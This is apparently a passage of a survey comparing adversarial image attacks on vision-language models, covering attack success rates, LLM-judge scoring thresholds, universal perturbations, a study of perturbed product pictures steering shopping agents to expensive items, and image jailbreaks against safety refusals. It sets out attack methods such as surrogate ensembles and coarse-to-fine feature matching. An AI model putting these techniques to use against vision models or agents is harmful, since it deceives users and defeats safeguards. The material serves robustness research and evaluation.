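AdvDiffVLM succeeded on 2% of the images in the M-Attack paper but on 29.1% in the study by Wang and colleagues, even though the second test had the higher threshold. A larger change to the images may explain the higher success rate. Wang and colleagues held the other attacks to a budget of 16 but ran AdvDiffVLM under its own settings, and they point out visible flaws in its images.

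### How newer attacks compare

Studies that disagree about an attack's success rate may still agree about which attack is stronger. Three of them tested several newer attacks on GPT-4o with 1,000 images, a budget of 16 and a threshold of 0.5:

| Attack | Jia, Gao and colleagues | Li, Xu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 60.3% | 57.6% | 68.1% |
| FOA-Attack | 75.1% | 63.9% | 71.2% |
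| M-Attack-V2 | Not tested | Not tested | 83.9% |
| MPCAttack | Not tested | 78.4% | 87.9% |
| PRAF-Attack | Not tested | Not tested | 92.5% |

FOA-Attack beat M-Attack in all three studies, but the gap varied from 15 points in its own paper to 6 in the study by Li, Xu and colleagues and 3 in the one by Wang and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues probably included FOA-Attack's second run with more clusters, without which the attack would be weaker. In their study, FOA-Attack took 2.3 times as long per image as M-Attack. In the original paper, it took 2.4 times as long with the second run and 1.3 times as long without it. Wang's team also included Xiaojun Jia, the first author of the FOA-Attack paper.

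MPCAttack's lead over M-Attack was more stable, at 21 points in its own paper and 20 in the study by Wang and colleagues.

PRAF-Attack's 92.5% is the highest rate in the table, and it was measured with a stricter threshold than M-Attack's 95%. The attack starts with a coarse version of the target image, reduced to 56 by 56 pixels and enlarged again, then uses a 112-pixel version and finally the full 224 pixels. The early steps fit the overall layout, and the later ones add detail.

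PRAF-Attack matches features from the encoders' intermediate layers as well as the final layer. It picks intermediate layers whose gradients point in much the same direction as the final layer's, on the assumption that these layers transfer better. Within them, it compares only the best-matching 60% of patches, which avoids forcing matches between unrelated regions.

Wang and colleagues tested these parts on 100 image pairs and five models, not including GPT-4o. The full attack had an average success rate of 81.4%. The average fell to 62.8% without the choice of inner layers, 77.6% without the coarse-to-fine targets, and 76.2% without the patch filter.

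PRAF-Attack adds InternVL3 and DINOv2 to M-Attack's three CLIP encoders, so its 24-point lead over M-Attack reflects both a new method and two extra surrogates. MPCAttack uses the same five surrogates as PRAF-Attack, so PRAF-Attack's lead of about 5 points over MPCAttack is a better measure of what the new method adds on GPT-4o.

A small lead of one attack over another can also change with the victim model or the threshold. Wang and colleagues found that MPCAttack beat M-Attack-V2 by 4 points on GPT-4o, 19 points on Gemini 3.1 and about 1 point on GPT-5.4. When they raised the threshold to 0.8, M-Attack-V2 led on GPT-4o, 39.5% to 38.3%.

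## How a model's reply is judged a success

In most of these studies, a language model judges whether an attack worked by comparing two short texts, without access to the images. Researchers can score thousands of replies this way, but the success rate depends on the threshold for success, the question put to the attacked model, and how often unaltered photographs would pass the same test.

### Scoring by similarity

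Li, Zhao and colleagues have the victim model describe the target image and then the altered source image. A judge model rates the similarity of the two descriptions, and a score above 0.3 counts as a success. Most later studies use a similar method, often with a higher threshold.

Because the victim writes both texts, its style affects both equally, but the test also compares the reply with the victim's own reading of the target, which may be wrong. If the victim mistakes a cake in the target image for a loaf of bread, "a loaf of bread" counts as a match. If the victim gave both images the same stock reply, such as a refusal, the judge could score the two texts near 1 unless the researchers removed such replies.

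The judge's instructions are lenient. Under them, the judge should give most weight to the main subject and ignore differences in wording and small details. Extra information shouldn't lower the score much unless it contradicts the other text.

### Scoring by keywords

The keyword matching rate (KMR) has three thresholds for success. A reply must contain at least a quarter, at least half, or all of the target's keywords. Words with a similar meaning also count. With three keywords, the thresholds require one, two or three matches.

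Suppose the source photograph shows a boy walking a dog, and the target shows a child eating cake, with the keywords "kid, eating, cake". The victim model describes the target as "A young child eats a slice of chocolate cake" and the altered photograph as "A small child sits at a kitchen table". The second description matches only "kid", one of the three keywords, so it passes at a threshold of 0.25 and fails at 0.5 and 1.0.

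The reply describes the same subject but leaves out details, so the similarity judge's instructions suggest a score between 0.5 and 0.7. It therefore succeeds at a threshold of 0.3, is borderline at 0.5, and probably fails at 0.7.

Other replies to the same altered photograph would score differently. The replies in this table are invented, and the similarity scores are estimates based on the judge's instructions.

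| Reply to the altered photograph | Keywords matched | KMR thresholds passed | Likely similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl eats a piece of birthday cake. | 3 of 3 | 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| A small child sits at a kitchen table. | 1 of 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| A bakery window displays several cakes. | 1 of 3 | 0.25 | About 0.3 |
| A boy walks a dog across a lawn. | 1 of 3 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.2 |
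| The image is blurry and abstract. | 0 of 3 | None | 0 |

The reply about the boy and the dog correctly describes the original photograph, so the attack failed completely. The reply still passes the loosest keyword test because "boy" matches "kid".

### How often failed attacks pass

Such chance matches appear in the published results. In the tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues, attacks with a success rate of 0% to 4% usually still matched at least one keyword in 3% to 9% of replies. For example, AttackVLM with a budget of 4 never passed the similarity test against Gemini 2.0 but matched a keyword in 9% of replies. AdvDiffVLM was an exception, matching a keyword in only 0% to 2% of replies.

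A control with unaltered photographs would measure these chance matches directly. The victim would describe each source photograph before the attack, and the judge would compare that description with the target's keywords. If *p*₀ is the share of unaltered photographs that match and *p* is the share of altered ones, a rough estimate of the attack's own effect is

(*p* − *p*₀) ÷ (1 − *p*₀).

This is the share of successes among images that would not have matched anyway, assuming that images that match by chance still match after the attack. Neither Li, Zhao and colleagues nor Jia, Gao and colleagues list keyword rates for unaltered photographs, but the rate for a failed attack can be used instead. With *p*₀ at 8%, M-Attack's keyword rate of 82% on GPT-4o would fall only to 80%.

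The correction matters much more for weak results. With a budget of 4, 5% of Claude 3.5's replies to M-Attack images matched a keyword, compared with 6% for AttackVLM, so the 5% is no evidence that M-Attack had any effect.

Requiring a reply to match more keywords reduces chance matches but also leaves out many partly successful attacks. For FOA-Attack on GPT-4o, Jia, Gao and colleagues report that 92% of replies matched at least one of three keywords, 76% at least two, and 27% all three.

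Similarity scores produce fewer chance successes with most victim models, though not all. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested four older attacks at a similarity threshold of 0.5. The attacks succeeded on 0% to 2% of images with eleven victim models, but on 9% to 16% with Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. M-Attack's 18.9% on that model is therefore only slightly better than the 16% for AttackVLM, which had almost no success against the other models.

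Identical stock replies are one possible cause of the near-perfect matches. On a smaller Gemma model, Jia, Gao and colleagues found that M-Attack succeeded three times as often as SSA-CWA at a threshold of 0.5 (23.0% against 7.6%). At 0.9, where the two descriptions must be almost the same, the rates were 2.9% and 2.3%. If the attacks had caused those near-perfect matches, the stronger attack should have produced many more of them. Reading the replies would show whether they were stock replies.

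### How the threshold changes the result

Jia, Gao and colleagues scored the same 1,000 altered images at five thresholds. The second column gives the judge's instructions for scores at or just above each threshold.

| Threshold | Meaning of the score | AnyAttack, GPT-4o | M-Attack, GPT-4o | FOA-Attack, GPT-4o | AnyAttack, Claude 3.5 | M-Attack, Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Same general theme | 40.8% | 86.8% | 94.8% | 19.1% | 17.9% |
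| 0.5 | Same subject, details missing | 8.2% | 60.3% | 75.1% | 4.6% | 6.0% |
| 0.7 | Same subject and core meaning | 1.8% | 38.8% | 57.9% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| 0.8 | Same subject, closely related descriptions | 0.6% | 23.6% | 37.2% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.9 | Almost the same meaning | 0.0% | 4.7% | 11.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

FOA-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o is 94.8% if a shared theme is enough, 37.2% if the descriptions must be closely related, and 11.2% if they must mean almost the same thing. The right threshold depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants a shop's image filter to mistake one type of product for another may need only the right subject, while someone planting a specific false claim also needs the right details.

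The threshold also affects comparisons between attacks. On GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeds about twice as often as AnyAttack at a threshold of 0.3, but about seven times as often at 0.5. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack is slightly ahead at 0.3, but M-Attack is ahead from 0.5 upwards. Li, Zhao and colleagues found the same reversal in their own run on 1,000 images. AnyAttack seems to produce many replies that are loosely related to the target and few that describe it well.

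The gap in success rate between FOA-Attack and M-Attack on GPT-4o is 8 percentage points at a threshold of 0.3, 19 at 0.7 and 6.5 at 0.9. It is smaller at 0.3 because both attacks succeed on most images, and at 0.9 because both usually fail.

### Scores that equal the threshold

The results from Li, Zhao and colleagues also suggest that the judge uses only a few round numbers, mostly the lower ends of the ranges in its instructions, such as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Their paper lists success rates at seven thresholds for two attacks and three victim models. In every case the rate is the same at 0.4 and 0.5, and the same at 0.6 and 0.7, so the judge apparently gave no scores within those gaps.

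The success rate then depends heavily on whether a score of exactly 0.3 passes. Both teams write that the score must exceed the threshold, but their figures fit better if an equal score also counts. For example, about 33% of AnyAttack's images on GPT-4o passed at 0.3 but failed at 0.5, and the average score for all images was 0.15. Given that overall average, the 33% can have averaged no more than about 0.34, even if every image that failed at 0.3 scored zero, so most of the 33% probably scored exactly 0.3.

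If so, applying "above 0.3" literally to the same scores would lower M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 86.8% to about 61%, the rate that Li, Zhao and colleagues report for a threshold of 0.5.

### Average similarity

Average similarity (AvgSim) avoids the choice of threshold by taking the mean of the judge's scores. It is also equal to the area under the curve of success rate against threshold:

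AvgSim = ∫₀¹ ASR(*t*) d*t*,

where ASR(*t*) is the share of images that score at least *t*. On GPT-4o, Jia, Gao and colleagues report an average of 0.59 for FOA-Attack and 0.50 for M-Attack.

Very different sets of replies can have the same average score. An average of 0.50 could mean that every reply got the subject right but missed the details, or that half the replies were perfect and the rest had nothing to do with the target. M-Attack's scores on GPT-4o were widely spread, with 13% of images below 0.3 and 24% at 0.8 or higher.

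AvgSim is most useful next to a success rate, because it shows whether a small lead comes from better descriptions or from a few scores that just crossed the threshold. Yuan and colleagues report that their attack had a 67.4% success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 65.9% for M-Attack-V2. The AvgSim scores were 0.545 and 0.544, so the replies were about equally close to the target on average.

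### Targeted and untargeted scoring

Li, Xu and colleagues use the same similarity judge for both types of attack. A targeted attack succeeds if the reply scores above 0.5 against the target, and an untargeted attack succeeds if the reply scores below 0.5 against the source. M-Attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 is 3.5% for targeted attacks and 53.2% for untargeted ones.

The table compares these rates on 1,000 images from the NIPS 2017 set. It also lists Claude's untargeted rates on Flickr30K, where human captions are the reference.

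| Attack | GPT-4o, targeted | GPT-4o, untargeted | Claude 3.5, targeted | Claude 3.5, untargeted | Claude 3.5, untargeted, Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 0.1% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 36.1% | 51.4% |
| AnyAttack | 0.8% | 13.4% | 0.4% | 42.2% | 55.4% |
| M-Attack | 57.6% | 91.7% | 3.5% | 53.2% | 51.6% |
| FOA-Attack | 63.9% | 93.0% | 7.3% | 61.8% | 53.6% |
| MPCAttack | 78.4% | 98.7% | 8.2% | 66.7% | 65.2% |

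Chain of Attack almost never gets its target into a reply and changes few of GPT-4o's descriptions, yet its untargeted rate on Claude 3.5 is 36.1%. Either Claude is unusually sensitive to small disturbances, or it often describes the same scene in different ways. For example, a one-sentence description of a street market might mention the fruit one time and the crowd another, and the judge could score their similarity below 0.5. The results therefore don't establish that M-Attack makes Claude misread half of all pictures.

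A control would have the victim model describe each unaltered photograph twice and compare the two descriptions. That control is missing, but if Chain of Attack's 36.1% is used in its place, the earlier formula reduces M-Attack's untargeted rate on Claude from 53.2% to about 27%. On Flickr30K, M-Attack's rate would fall to almost zero because it is nearly the same as Chain of Attack's. MPCAttack still stands out in both tests, so some of its effect on Claude is probably real.

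The untargeted results on GPT-4o are much easier to interpret because the weak attacks have low success rates. Most of M-Attack's 91.7% must therefore come from the attack.

### Vague replies and replies that mention both pictures

Many replies neither describe the source image accurately nor describe the target. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that vague replies made up 6% to 21% of the failures of three older attacks on GPT-4o, 11% to 29% on Claude 3.5 and 45% to 76% on Gemini 2.0.

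A vague reply counts as a failed attack in a targeted test because it doesn't describe the target, but it can easily count as a success in an untargeted test because it doesn't describe the source either. Such a reply may not be false, as when a model calls a damaged picture blurry. Untargeted rates based on similarity therefore combine false descriptions with lost detail, and a model that admits uncertainty can look more vulnerable than one that guesses. The Bard study was stricter and counted an attack as successful only if the model named the main object wrongly.

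A reply can also describe both pictures, such as "A boy walks a dog past a poster of a child eating cake". This matches all three target keywords, even though it also describes the original scene correctly. The similarity score is harder to predict, because the instructions to accept extra information would tend to raise it and the different main subject would tend to lower it. If the reply scored high against both references, it would count as a targeted success and an untargeted failure.

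The results from Li, Xu and colleagues limit how often GPT-4o's replies can have matched both the source and target images, provided that they scored the same altered images for targeted and untargeted success, as their description suggests. M-Attack's untargeted rate was 91.7%, so only 8.3% of replies still matched the source, and at most that share matched both. At least 49% matched the target alone, and at least another 34% matched neither.

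### Yes-or-no questions

Some studies ask the victim model a direct question instead of requesting a description. Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, altered 100 images from the NIPS 2017 set using an image classifier as the surrogate. Their method disturbs the surrogate's internal features while computing the perturbation, so the perturbation has to work despite the disturbance. Each target was a label rather than a picture, such as "unicycle" for a photograph of a speedboat.

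Liang and colleagues then asked each model whether the image was a photo of the target label, yes or no. GPT-4o answered yes for 27 images, Claude 3.5 for 45, and the open models Qwen2-VL and Llama-3.2 for 47 and 43. The team counted refusals and uncertain answers separately. Llama-3.2 gave 15 of these, so its success rate is 43% of all images, or 51% of those it answered clearly.

Claude 3.5 was thus easier to fool than GPT-4o, the opposite of what most description tests show. The type of question may explain this, because the model only has to accept a label instead of producing it unprompted. But the attack and surrogate were different too, and changing the surrogate can greatly alter the gap between Claude and GPT-4o. The study also doesn't report how often the models answered yes when asked whether the original speedboat photographs showed a unicycle, so it is unclear how many of the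 27 and 45 yes answers the attack caused.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested the same attacks with image descriptions and yes-or-no questions, using different images for each. When the models described NIPS 2017 images, M-Attack's targeted success rate was higher on GPT-5 (67.6%) than on GPT-4o (57.6%). When they answered yes-or-no questions about images from the MME collection, the rate was much lower on GPT-5 (27.9%) than on GPT-4o (53.7%).

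The MME test is particularly sensitive to a victim model's tendency to say yes or no. The team left out questions whose correct answer is no, because they found that these often had little to do with the picture. Answering yes to a question about the target image therefore counts as a targeted success, and answering no to a question about the source image counts as an untargeted one. A model that always said yes would have a targeted rate of 100% and an untargeted rate of 0%, regardless of the attack.

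Claude 3.5's results look like those of a model that often says no. M-Attack's success rates on it were 4.4% targeted and 59.6% untargeted. MPCAttack, which is considerably stronger on most models, raised the untargeted rate only to 64.1%.

### How reliable are the judges?

Li, Zhao and colleagues reviewed 20% of the outputs from keyword matching by hand for consistency, but they don't report how often people and GPT-4o agreed. The review also didn't cover the similarity scores, which produced the headline success rate. Later studies mostly reuse the same instructions with various judge models, and changing the judge can itself affect comparisons between model generations.

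The strongest evidence against judge models comes from research on jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels for 6,642 replies to harmful requests, generated by four open models under several attacks. An initial judge had flagged every reply as harmful, but human labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases, or about 22%.

The researchers then selected a balanced set of 2,746 replies, on which random guessing would be right half the time. Many judges did little better than that. One judge correctly classified 45% of the replies that Llama-3.1-8B gave to plain harmful requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold didn't fix this, because harmful and harmless replies often received similar scores. On some types of request, almost all the judges agreed on the wrong answer, so agreement between judges didn't guarantee accuracy.

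These errors changed which attack looked strongest. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless reply by mistake. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that were truly harmful.

The figures in *A Coin Flip for Safety* don't apply directly to image descriptions. People labelled only the replies that an initial judge had flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals and made the remaining replies harder to judge than a full set. Deciding whether a reply is harmful also takes more interpretation than deciding whether two captions describe the same scene. Some jailbreaks produce garbled text that a judge can misclassify, whereas a successful adversarial image usually produces an ordinary caption.

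Most transfer attacks on images also get no feedback from the judge while they compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can't be optimized to exploit the judge's mistakes. FOA-Attack is a partial exception, because it tries again with more clusters when the first attempt fails. If a judge wrongly passed 5% of failed attempts and its errors were independent, it would pass at least one of two failed attempts almost 10% of the time.

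With image captions, the judge's errors are probably most common in the middle of the scale, where the score depends on whether two scenes share a theme or a subject. About 26% of M-Attack's images on GPT-4o passed at a threshold of 0.3 but failed at 0.5, so even moderate errors in that range could change its success rate by several points. Measuring those errors would require people to rate a sample of the same caption pairs, including rejected pairs, separately for each victim model.

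## Success rates for other goals: universal perturbations, safety refusals and agents

Most of the success rates so far measure how often an attacker can make a model misdescribe one particular picture. Researchers also use "success rate" for attacks with other goals, such as finding one perturbation that works on many photographs, making a shopping agent buy the wrong product, or getting a model to answer a request it should refuse.

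### One perturbation for many photographs

A universal perturbation is a single pattern of changes that an attacker can add to any photograph, so each target needs only one calculation. Lu and colleagues developed such an attack, called TarVRoM-Attack. In simplified form, it looks for the perturbation that maximises

(1/*n*) Σᵢ cos( *f*(*xᵢ* + *δ*), *f*(*t*) ), subject to max |*δ*| ≤ ε,

where *x*₁ to *xₙ* are the photographs used in the calculation. The same *δ* has to work on all of them, so it can't depend on a shadow or an outline that happens to appear in one.

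The team built each perturbation on 20 photographs (the seen images) and then added it to 30 others (the unseen images). Only success on the unseen images shows that the perturbation generalises, since it may simply fit the 20 it was built on. The budget was 16 and the similarity threshold 0.3, as in M-Attack's main experiment.

| Attack | GPT-4o, seen | GPT-4o, unseen | Gemini 2.0, seen | Gemini 2.0, unseen | Claude, seen | Claude, unseen |
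|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack | 93.0% | 3.3% | 85.4% | 3.1% | 18.0% | 2.6% |
| Earlier universal method | 66.7% | 38.0% | 61.3% | 36.8% | 13.8% | 8.7% |
| TarVRoM-Attack | 85.5% | 61.7% | 75.5% | 56.7% | 25.0% | 15.9% |

The earlier universal method is the team's own adaptation of FOA-Attack to an older objective for universal perturbations. On GPT-4o, the new attack's success rate falls by 24 percentage points from seen to unseen images, while that of FOA-Attack, which fits each perturbation to one photograph, falls by 90.

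Many of the successes on unseen images were loose matches. GPT-4o's replies had an average similarity score of 0.27, so even if every failure scored zero, the 61.7% that passed averaged at most about 0.45. About 10% of replies contained all three of the target's keywords.

The number of photographs used to build the perturbation makes a large difference:

| Photographs used | TarVRoM-Attack, seen | TarVRoM-Attack, unseen | Earlier universal method, unseen |
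|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% | 9.0% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 98.0% | 27.0% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 61.7% | 38.0% |

With two photographs, the attack almost always works on those two and rarely on others. The seen rates in that row probably come from about 20 attempts per model, because they are all multiples of 5% for both methods and all three models. The rise in the unseen rate is much too large to be explained by small samples, and it had not levelled off at 20 photographs.

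Lu and colleagues also measured how much each part of their method adds on unseen images. Comparing the photographs with several views of the target at each step, including one centred on the region that the surrogate attends to most, raised success on GPT-4o from 38.0% to 51.0%. Giving more weight to patches that already resemble the target added one point. Starting with a perturbation trained on many targets, instead of starting from zero, added the remaining 10 points. This starting point also reduced the computation needed, since 50 rounds with it achieved 54.7%, compared with 52.0% after 300 rounds without it.

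Reported success rates for UnivIntruder, an earlier universal attack, also differ widely between tests. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reported rates of up to 80% on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Lu and colleagues measured 17.9% for the same attack on GPT-4o with unseen images. UnivIntruder aims at a class named in words, such as "cat", whereas the later test required a reply similar to the description of a particular target photograph. The 80% is also a best result, while the 17.9% is an average over many targets. These differences could explain much of the gap, but neither study isolates their effects.

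### Shopping agents and prices

An AI agent takes actions for its user, such as clicking on a web page. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) studied whether a merchant could make a shopping agent choose an expensive product by altering the product's picture. They created 200 shopping scenarios modelled on Amazon, eBay and Taobao, each with a cheap product ($10 to $50) and an expensive one ($200 to $2,000). The model received a screenshot and an instruction such as "Buy cheapest", and replied with the position where it would click. The attack succeeded if that position was on the expensive product.

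The perturbation changed only the expensive product's picture, with a budget of 8, and left the price unchanged. The attacker optimized it both to make the surrogates click on that product and to make the picture's features resemble those of cheap goods. On Mobile-Agent-v2, an open agent whose model the attacker could fully access, either objective alone gave a success rate of 45% or less, and the two together gave 82%.

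GPT-4o chose the expensive product in 2% of scenarios with unaltered pictures. The rate was 13% with perturbations built using only Qwen-VL as a surrogate and 16% using only LLaVA-1.6. Using both surrogates raised it to 41%, and adding more brought it to 45% at most. As with image descriptions, testing with only one surrogate would have made GPT-4o look much safer.

Qian and Kang say that their percentages are rounded and describe these 200 scenarios, and are not formal estimates of a wider rate. The difference between 41% and 45% is about eight scenarios, so it is weak evidence that the extra surrogates helped.

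Success is also easier because the model chooses between only two products. A model that picked one at random would choose the expensive product half the time, and any wrong choice is the one the attacker wants. A perturbation may therefore succeed by making GPT-4o's choice less reliable, even if it doesn't make the luxury item look cheap. AdvDiffVLM succeeded on 33% of images in this test, compared with 2% in M-Attack's tests, where GPT-4o had to describe the target. Qian and Kang reimplemented AdvDiffVLM, so the change of goal may not account for the whole difference.

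In an informal review of the models' written reasoning after successful attacks, 45% of the explanations mentioned the high price but still called the product good value, 30% ignored the price, and 25% attached a price to the wrong product. These explanations may be rationalisations, so they are limited evidence of what caused the choices.

In a supplementary test, success also varied with the user's instruction, from about 68% when the user set a strict $50 limit to 95% when the user asked for "the best deal ASAP". But an expensive product can be the better deal, so choosing it in response to the vague request isn't clearly a mistake.

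The test covers a single click, while a working agent may take several steps, use other tools and correct its errors. It also assumes that the attacker knows the page layout or has the screenshot, but a merchant who only uploads a picture may have neither. Agents can also check prices separately before they act. On Mobile-Agent-v2, this check cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 12%, but accuracy on unaltered pages fell from 96% to 88%.

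### Image attacks on safety refusals

Earlier work had found text jailbreaks that transferred from open models to commercial ones, and it seemed likely that image jailbreaks would transfer too.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether jailbreak images transfer between models, using more than 40 open models. Their images always worked on the models used to build them, even when one image had to work on eight models at once, but had little or no effect on other models. The team did not restrict the attack to small perturbations, so it could change the image far more than the description attacks can, yet it still failed to transfer.

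Partial transfer appeared only between nearly identical models. In one test, the models started with the same components and differed only in some extra training data. A judge model's score for harmful and helpful replies rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) also found that transfer failed in models that process pictures and text together from the start.

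Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that serious efforts to find transferable attacks had mostly failed, not that such attacks were impossible. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, later reported an average success rate of 32% on three small commercial models, compared with 20% without an attack. They did not include GPT-4o in that average.

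### Why refusals are harder to change than descriptions

An attack that aims to change a model's description of an image can copy the features of a real picture, which the projector and language model then process as usual. The shopping attack also works mainly by changing what the agent perceives, because the agent is already willing to buy something, although the price printed on the page also influences its choice.

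An attack on refusals has to produce features that change what the language model will do, because no ordinary picture would be correctly described as "answer this harmful request". Which features do this depends on how the company trained the model and connected it to the encoder.

The 2024 experiments suggest that the connection matters. Attacks failed to transfer even between models with the same vision encoder, including two that started with identical components but whose developers trained the projector differently. Safety training alone cannot explain the failures, because they also occurred with language models that had not received it.

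Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a mathematical explanation. Imagine two networks that give the same answer to every input but represent it differently inside. The first computes *w* · *φ*(*x*), where *φ*(*x*) is its internal representation of the input and *w* is a list of weights. The second uses a rotated version of the same representation and adjusts its weights to match. Any change to the input affects both answers equally. But adding a change *r* directly to the internal representation shifts the first answer by *w* · *r* and the second by

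*w* · (*Qr*),

where *Q* is the rotation that relates the two representations. The two effects are generally different unless the representations line up. If *Q* is random and the representation has *H* dimensions, the strongest attack on the first network has an average effect on the second of only about √(2/(π*H*)) of its original size. For 4,096 dimensions that is roughly 1%, and the effect is as likely to push the answer the wrong way as the right way.

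Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on the language model much like a change to its internal representation, because each model's projector converts the image in its own way. No pair of open models they compared had similar image features just after the projector. Text attacks, which don't pass through a projector, could transfer between models from the same collection.

Random rotations are a simplification, and the experiments on multimodal models covered only open ones with a separate encoder and projector. The argument also doesn't explain on its own why description attacks transfer so well. They probably transfer because they imitate features of real pictures, which every projector has learned to interpret, while an attack on refusals may depend on unusual features that only one projector passes on in the right form.

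### Why the rates cannot be pooled or ranked

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a success rate as an estimate of a probability. The attacker's goals, the conditions of the attack and the definition of success determine which probability the rate estimates. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the probabilities they estimate are comparable. The paper likens some published comparisons of jailbreaks to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

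A success rate pooled across different goals depends on the mix of tests. Suppose two models are equally vulnerable, and attacks on both succeed 90% of the time for descriptions and 10% of the time for refusals. A team that runs 80 description tests and 20 refusal tests on the first model will report a pooled rate of 74%. Another team that runs 20 description tests and 80 refusal tests on the second will report 26%.

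Ranking the goals by their published rates is also unreliable. On GPT-4o, universal perturbations succeeded on 61.7% of unseen photographs and the shopping attack in 41% of scenarios, but the shopping attack had half the perturbation budget and used different surrogates. To succeed, a universal perturbation had to produce a loosely similar description, while the shopping attack had to produce one of two possible clicks. The rates also differ without an attack, when GPT-4o chose the expensive product only 2% of the time and the small commercial models answered 20% of the harmful requests.

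A comparison within one study is more informative when the images, budget and judge stay the same. So to show that a universal perturbation is a harder goal, it is better to compare TarVRoM-Attack's success rate with FOA-Attack's in the tests by Lu and colleagues than with the 95% that another study reported for M-Attack.

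## Perturbation budget and visibility

Most of the success rates so far come from tests with a budget of 16, which is a conventional choice. A smaller budget makes the change harder to see but usually lowers the success rate, so a single reported rate is one point on a curve of success rate against budget, ASR(ε).

### How success rises with the budget

Li, Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack at three budgets, with a similarity threshold of 0.3:

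| Budget (ε) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

The gap in M-Attack's success rate between two models depends on the perturbation budget. Its rate on GPT-4o is 15 percentage points higher than on Gemini at ε = 4, 36 points higher at 8 and 17 points higher at 16. The gap between Gemini and Claude grows from 10 points to 41 and then 49 over the same budgets. M-Attack succeeds about 16 times as often on GPT-4o as on Claude at ε = 8, but only about three times as often at 16.

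A team that tested only at ε = 8 might conclude that Claude 3.5 is nearly immune and that AnyAttack, which succeeded on 6% of images, is a stronger attack on it than M-Attack.

When ε increased from 8 to 16, the share of GPT-4o's replies that contained at least half of the target's keywords rose only from 50% to 54%, while Gemini 2.0's share rose from 32% to 53%. GPT-4o's share was still far below 100%, so a poor match between the surrogates and GPT-4o may have limited the attack more than the budget did.

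Zhao, Li and colleagues repeated the exercise on newer models, with both M-Attack and M-Attack-V2:

| Model | M-Attack, ε = 4 | M-Attack, ε = 8 | M-Attack, ε = 16 | V2, ε = 4 | V2, ε = 8 | V2, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 23% | 40% | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8% | 18% | 40% | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6% | 12% | 24% | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 47% | 88% | 20% | 69% | 94% |
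| Grok 4.7 | 24% | 75% | 95% | 57% | 98% | 100% |

With M-Attack-V2, the gap in attack success rate between Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra is 44 percentage points at ε = 4, 54 at ε = 8 and 32 at ε = 16. It narrows at ε = 16 because Grok's rate is close to 100% and can barely rise further.

The same ceiling hides differences between attacks. On Grok, M-Attack-V2 beats M-Attack by 33 points at ε = 4 but by only 5 points at ε = 16, where both succeed on nearly every image. On GPT-6 Astra, M-Attack-V2's lead grows from 9 points to 28 because both attacks mostly fail at the smallest budget.

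When success rates are already near their maximum, a stricter test can reveal some of the effect of a larger budget. Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 raised M-Attack-V2's success rate on Grok by two points, but it raised the share of replies containing all the target's keywords from 40% to 50%.

Small changes in success rate along these curves may be unrelated to the budget. In the paper's main comparison, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 60% of images against GPT-6 Astra and 76% against GPT-6 Luna at ε = 16. On these curves, the rates at the same budget are 68% and 58%. Both tests used the same surrogates, and the paper doesn't explain the differences. On Luna, the 18-point difference is twice the rise from ε = 8 to ε = 16.

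### The budget needed for a fixed success rate

Researchers can also fix the success rate and ask what budget the attack needs to reach it. Let ε\*(*x*) be the smallest budget at which an attack works on image *x*. If a larger budget never turns a success into a failure, then

ASR(ε) = share of images with ε\*(*x*) ≤ ε,

and the budget at which the curve crosses 50% is the median of ε\*. The condition holds for the best possible attack, because any perturbation that fits within a budget of 4 also fits within 8. A particular transfer attack could break it, since a larger perturbation may fit the surrogates better and the victim worse.

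Drawing straight lines between the measured points gives rough estimates of the budget needed for 50% success:

| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 6 | Below 4 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | No curve |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 9 | No curve |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Above 16 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Above 16 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Above 16 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 | Above 16 | No curve |

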